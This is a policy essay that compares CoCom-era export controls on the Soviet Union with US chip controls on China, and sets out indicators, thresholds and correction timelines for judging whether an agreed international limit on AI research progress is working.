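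### Gustafson's argument about absorption

Gustafson thought American officials paid too much attention to what a machine could do and too little to what the buyer could learn from it. An import has lasting effects only if the buyer can make it work, spread it beyond a few showcase factories, and use it to develop something better. In most civilian industries the Soviet Union did this badly. Its own obstacles to innovation, he wrote, "dwarf those of the most stringent embargo" that the West could devise.

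Soviet managers had to meet production quotas. Installing a new process meant stopping the line, so a manager risked missing this year's quota for gains that someone else might enjoy later. By some Western estimates, every rouble spent on foreign equipment also required about five more for buildings, supplies and training. Soviet ministries bought Western plants to fix urgent shortages and reformed their research separately, so the two efforts seldom helped each other.

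Unlike most civilian industry, Soviet military industry had first claim on the best people and materials and already had the skills to learn from a foreign machine, so Gustafson saw a clear case for export controls there. The Il'ich grinders showed that a civilian factory could also do well once Moscow gave the project enough money and attention.

His argument implies that keeping an item from a target that absorbs technology well is worth more but won't last as long. The skills that would have let the target make good use of the item also help it find a substitute. Controls on a capable rival, such as an AI company with good researchers and plenty of chips, can therefore be more valuable in the first year than controls on the Soviet Union were, and much less valuable in the tenth.

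### Two readings of CoCom

Lind and Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, draw three lessons from CoCom for today's American controls on China.

Export controls grow because military and civilian technology overlap, presidents use controls to punish a rival's behaviour, and politicians attack officials who leave anything out. During the Cold War, these pressures kept ordinary personal computers on the control list after anyone could buy one in a shop. American chip controls on China have also grown. In October 2023 the United States extended its licensing requirements to another 43 countries, and in December 2024 it added 24 types of chip-making equipment and a kind of fast memory. A longer list gives officials more licence applications to judge and allies more reasons to object.

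The second is that the target gets the technology anyway. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had about a thousand KGB officers working to steal foreign technology. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through intelligence operations. Lind and Mastanduno agree with Gustafson that the Soviet economy then wasted much of it. They think Chinese companies are far better at using what they get, and cite the smartphone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip that Huawei released in 2023 and the DeepSeek-R1 model of January 2025.

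The third lesson is that controls damage alliances. In the early 1980s Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments told the companies to continue. At the time, trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of the allies' total. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so Lind and Mastanduno expect worse quarrels now. They advise against creating a new CoCom because it would force countries to choose sides.

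Others think CoCom did its job. Galeev and Sastry write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", despite constant complaints at the time and a long list of smuggled computers. They rely partly on Soviet archives, which show agencies bidding against one another for the same Western machines. A truck factory, a weapons plant, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all want the same IBM computer. Scarcity made such machines more costly to get, and the Soviet Union never built a computer industry that could compete abroad.

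*Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a master's thesis based on American government records and Soviet sources, argues that Western controls and Soviet choices together widened the gap in computing far more than anyone had expected. Soviet computer scientists were serious competitors in the late 1950s. In 1967, within months of Washington's decision to allow some sales of production lines for simple computers to Eastern Europe, the Soviet government chose to import and copy Western machines. It moved money away from its own designers, and Soviet computing followed the West from then on.

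This is an odd success for export controls, because the Soviet government made the disastrous decision to stop funding its own designers when the controls loosened. If the controls had stayed tight, it might have kept funding them and fallen less far behind. Cappiello's history supports the claim that Western policy affected the gap, but it doesn't show that stricter controls would have widened it.

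The two readings differ less on the facts than on what to compare them with. Lind and Mastanduno treat the shrinking American lead in microelectronics as evidence that the controls failed. They cite a Pentagon estimate, based on documents from a Soviet defector, that the lead fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Someone who favours controls could reply that keeping a lead of at least four years after a decade of organised theft is a good result. The fall doesn't show who is right, because neither side knows what the lead would have been without CoCom.

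Estimates of the American technological lead are shaky. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export-control work, put the lead in electronics at two to five years and credited export controls with part of it. The defector's documents imply a lead about twice as long then. The two estimates may cover different products, but a disagreement that large could hide the whole effect of the controls.

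Lind and Mastanduno's evidence on China has the same gap. They suggest that scarcity may have pushed Chinese companies to innovate faster, but those companies might have done even better with all the chips they wanted. An expert they quote estimated that a Chinese company could need 3,000 or more of the weaker permitted chips to match 1,000 of the best ones, which suggests that the controls did hinder Chinese companies.

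CoCom probably delayed Soviet computing and some Soviet weapons. Philip Hanson, who wrote a history of Soviet technology imports that Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, also concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. The Soviet system was the larger cause of the technology gap with the West, but nobody has separated its effect from the embargo's.

### How to judge a limit on AI research

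A government that limits AI research could avoid some of these arguments by publishing a forecast before the limit starts. Independent forecasters would estimate how fast models would improve without the limit, and give a margin of error. The government could also bring companies under the limit at different times. If the limit applies to three companies from January and three more from April, the second group's progress before April gives some idea of what the first group would have done without the limit. The comparison would be imperfect, since a company that expects a limit in April may rush its experiments in March.

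Even with a good forecast, we can detect only large effects. METR put Anthropic's recent rate of improvement at 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. If a limit cut the recent rate by a quarter, and the uncertainty stayed proportionally the same, the new estimate would be about 1.4, with a range of 1.1 to 2.1. The two ranges overlap so much that nobody could be confident the limit had any effect. Cutting the rate by half would give a range of about 0.75 to 1.4, which is clearly different because it falls entirely below the original range.

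Suppose the United States and China agree to halve the speed of AI progress for a year, and American models start six months ahead. The table gives five signs to watch. The thresholds are judgements, and officials would need to agree on them in advance.

| Sign | What would count as failure | How soon it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between leading and following models | The gap falls from six months to four, or both sides improve at the old speed | Four to six months |
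| Share of research led by AI | The share stays above the agreed level for two months, or people approve AI's decisions without reading them | Weeks |
| Unexplained capability gains | Two models in a row beat the forecast range, and declared research doesn't explain it | Three to nine months |
| Detected violations | Inspectors miss more than half of the violations planted to test them | Weeks for planted violations, perhaps years for real ones |
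| Use of freed resources | Less than half of the freed compute goes to the agreed uses, or safety work misses its milestones | Two weeks to a month for compute, six months or more for results |

The gap between American and Chinese companies is measured here in months of progress at the speed before the slowdown. If American companies slowed by half and Chinese companies did not slow at all, the gap would shrink by half a month every month, falling from six months to four after four months. A steady gap would not prove that both sides were complying, because they could be cheating equally, so evaluators would also have to check how fast models were improving. At METR's latest doubling rate, the length of task that models can handle would grow about 3.2-fold in six months. At half that speed, it would grow about 1.8-fold. Evaluators would need access to private models as well as public ones,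 because companies might keep their best models private.

The share of research led by AI is quick to measure from a company's logs, but easy to manipulate. A company could lower a figure like the 26% Anthropic estimated for Claude by having employees sign off on decisions an AI system had made. Inspectors could check how long the approvals took, since someone who approves 400 experiments in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each.

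A fall in this share would show only that companies were obeying the rule. If AI's share dropped to 10% and progress continued at the same pace, either the companies were hiding work or AI had contributed less to the speed-up than people thought. Tadepalli's argument that research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration makes the second explanation plausible. If that explanation were correct, the government would need to limit something else.

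The US Navy noticed that Soviet submarines had become harder to hear. Several causes fitted the evidence, but officials settled too quickly on one. Officials could make the same mistake with a surprisingly good AI model, since some models will exceed forecasts without any violation. If forecasters give a range that should contain 95% of results, about one in 40 compliant models will score above it. A regulator that tests 20 models a year should expect one such false alarm every two years.

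The number of violations detected means little on its own, because zero could mean that everyone complied or that inspectors missed every violation. Planting violations helps to distinguish the two. Suppose officials secretly arrange 20 forbidden experiments at companies whose senior managers have agreed to the test, and inspectors find 15, a detection rate of about 75%. If inspectors also find six real violations, the true number is probably around eight. It could be much higher, because real violators hide their work more carefully.

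Freed resources matter because a delay helps only if someone uses it well. In Dean and Larsen's example, the limit would free 46% of a company's compute for other work. Officials could see within a month whether the company was using those chips to serve customers and run safety experiments, or had returned them to capabilities research under another name. Judging the quality of the safety work takes longer, so the company should commit beforehand to specific results, such as a test that catches a deliberately deceptive model nine times in ten. If it has made no progress towards any of them after six months, the limit is imposing a heavy burden and improving safety very little.

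### Less time to learn from mistakes

CoCom had decades to find out what worked. Its members reviewed their lists every three or four years, which gave them about a dozen chances to make corrections. The letter that exposed Kongsberg's sale came more than four years after the contract, and the members still had time to tighten their rules. Soviet submarines had become much harder to hear, but according to Wrubel the United States still led in submarine technology, though by a smaller margin.

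American chip controls already have to work faster than that. The US government issued its main rules in October 2022 and revised them substantially in October 2023 and December 2024. Gregory Allen, an analyst quoted by Lind and Mastanduno, complained that companies look for loopholes every day while the government manages "one update per year". At METR's latest rate, the length of task that AI models can handle grows about tenfold in a year.

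Suppose officials need three months to collect evidence that a limit on AI research is failing, three to agree on a change and three to put it into effect. Over those nine months, models would become able to handle tasks almost six times as long. A technology that doubles in capability every five years would improve by only about 11% in that time. If the limit began in January 2027, officials could complete only one such correction before March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

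Mistakes are also harder to undo with AI than with machine tools, because a copied model works just as well years later, while a smuggled mill needs spare parts and eventually wears out.

One advantage of fast progress is that the people judging a limit get evidence sooner. The Soviet navy took years to build a submarine, but a follower's new model may appear within months of a leak. In the example, deciding and acting take up most of the nine months. Governments could save much of that time by agreeing in advance how to respond to each sign. An automatic response to a noisy measurement will sometimes be wrong, so the first response should be easy to reverse. For instance, governments could send inspectors to a company within a week of an unexplained gain, and make it stop its largest experiments only if the inspectors found undeclared work.
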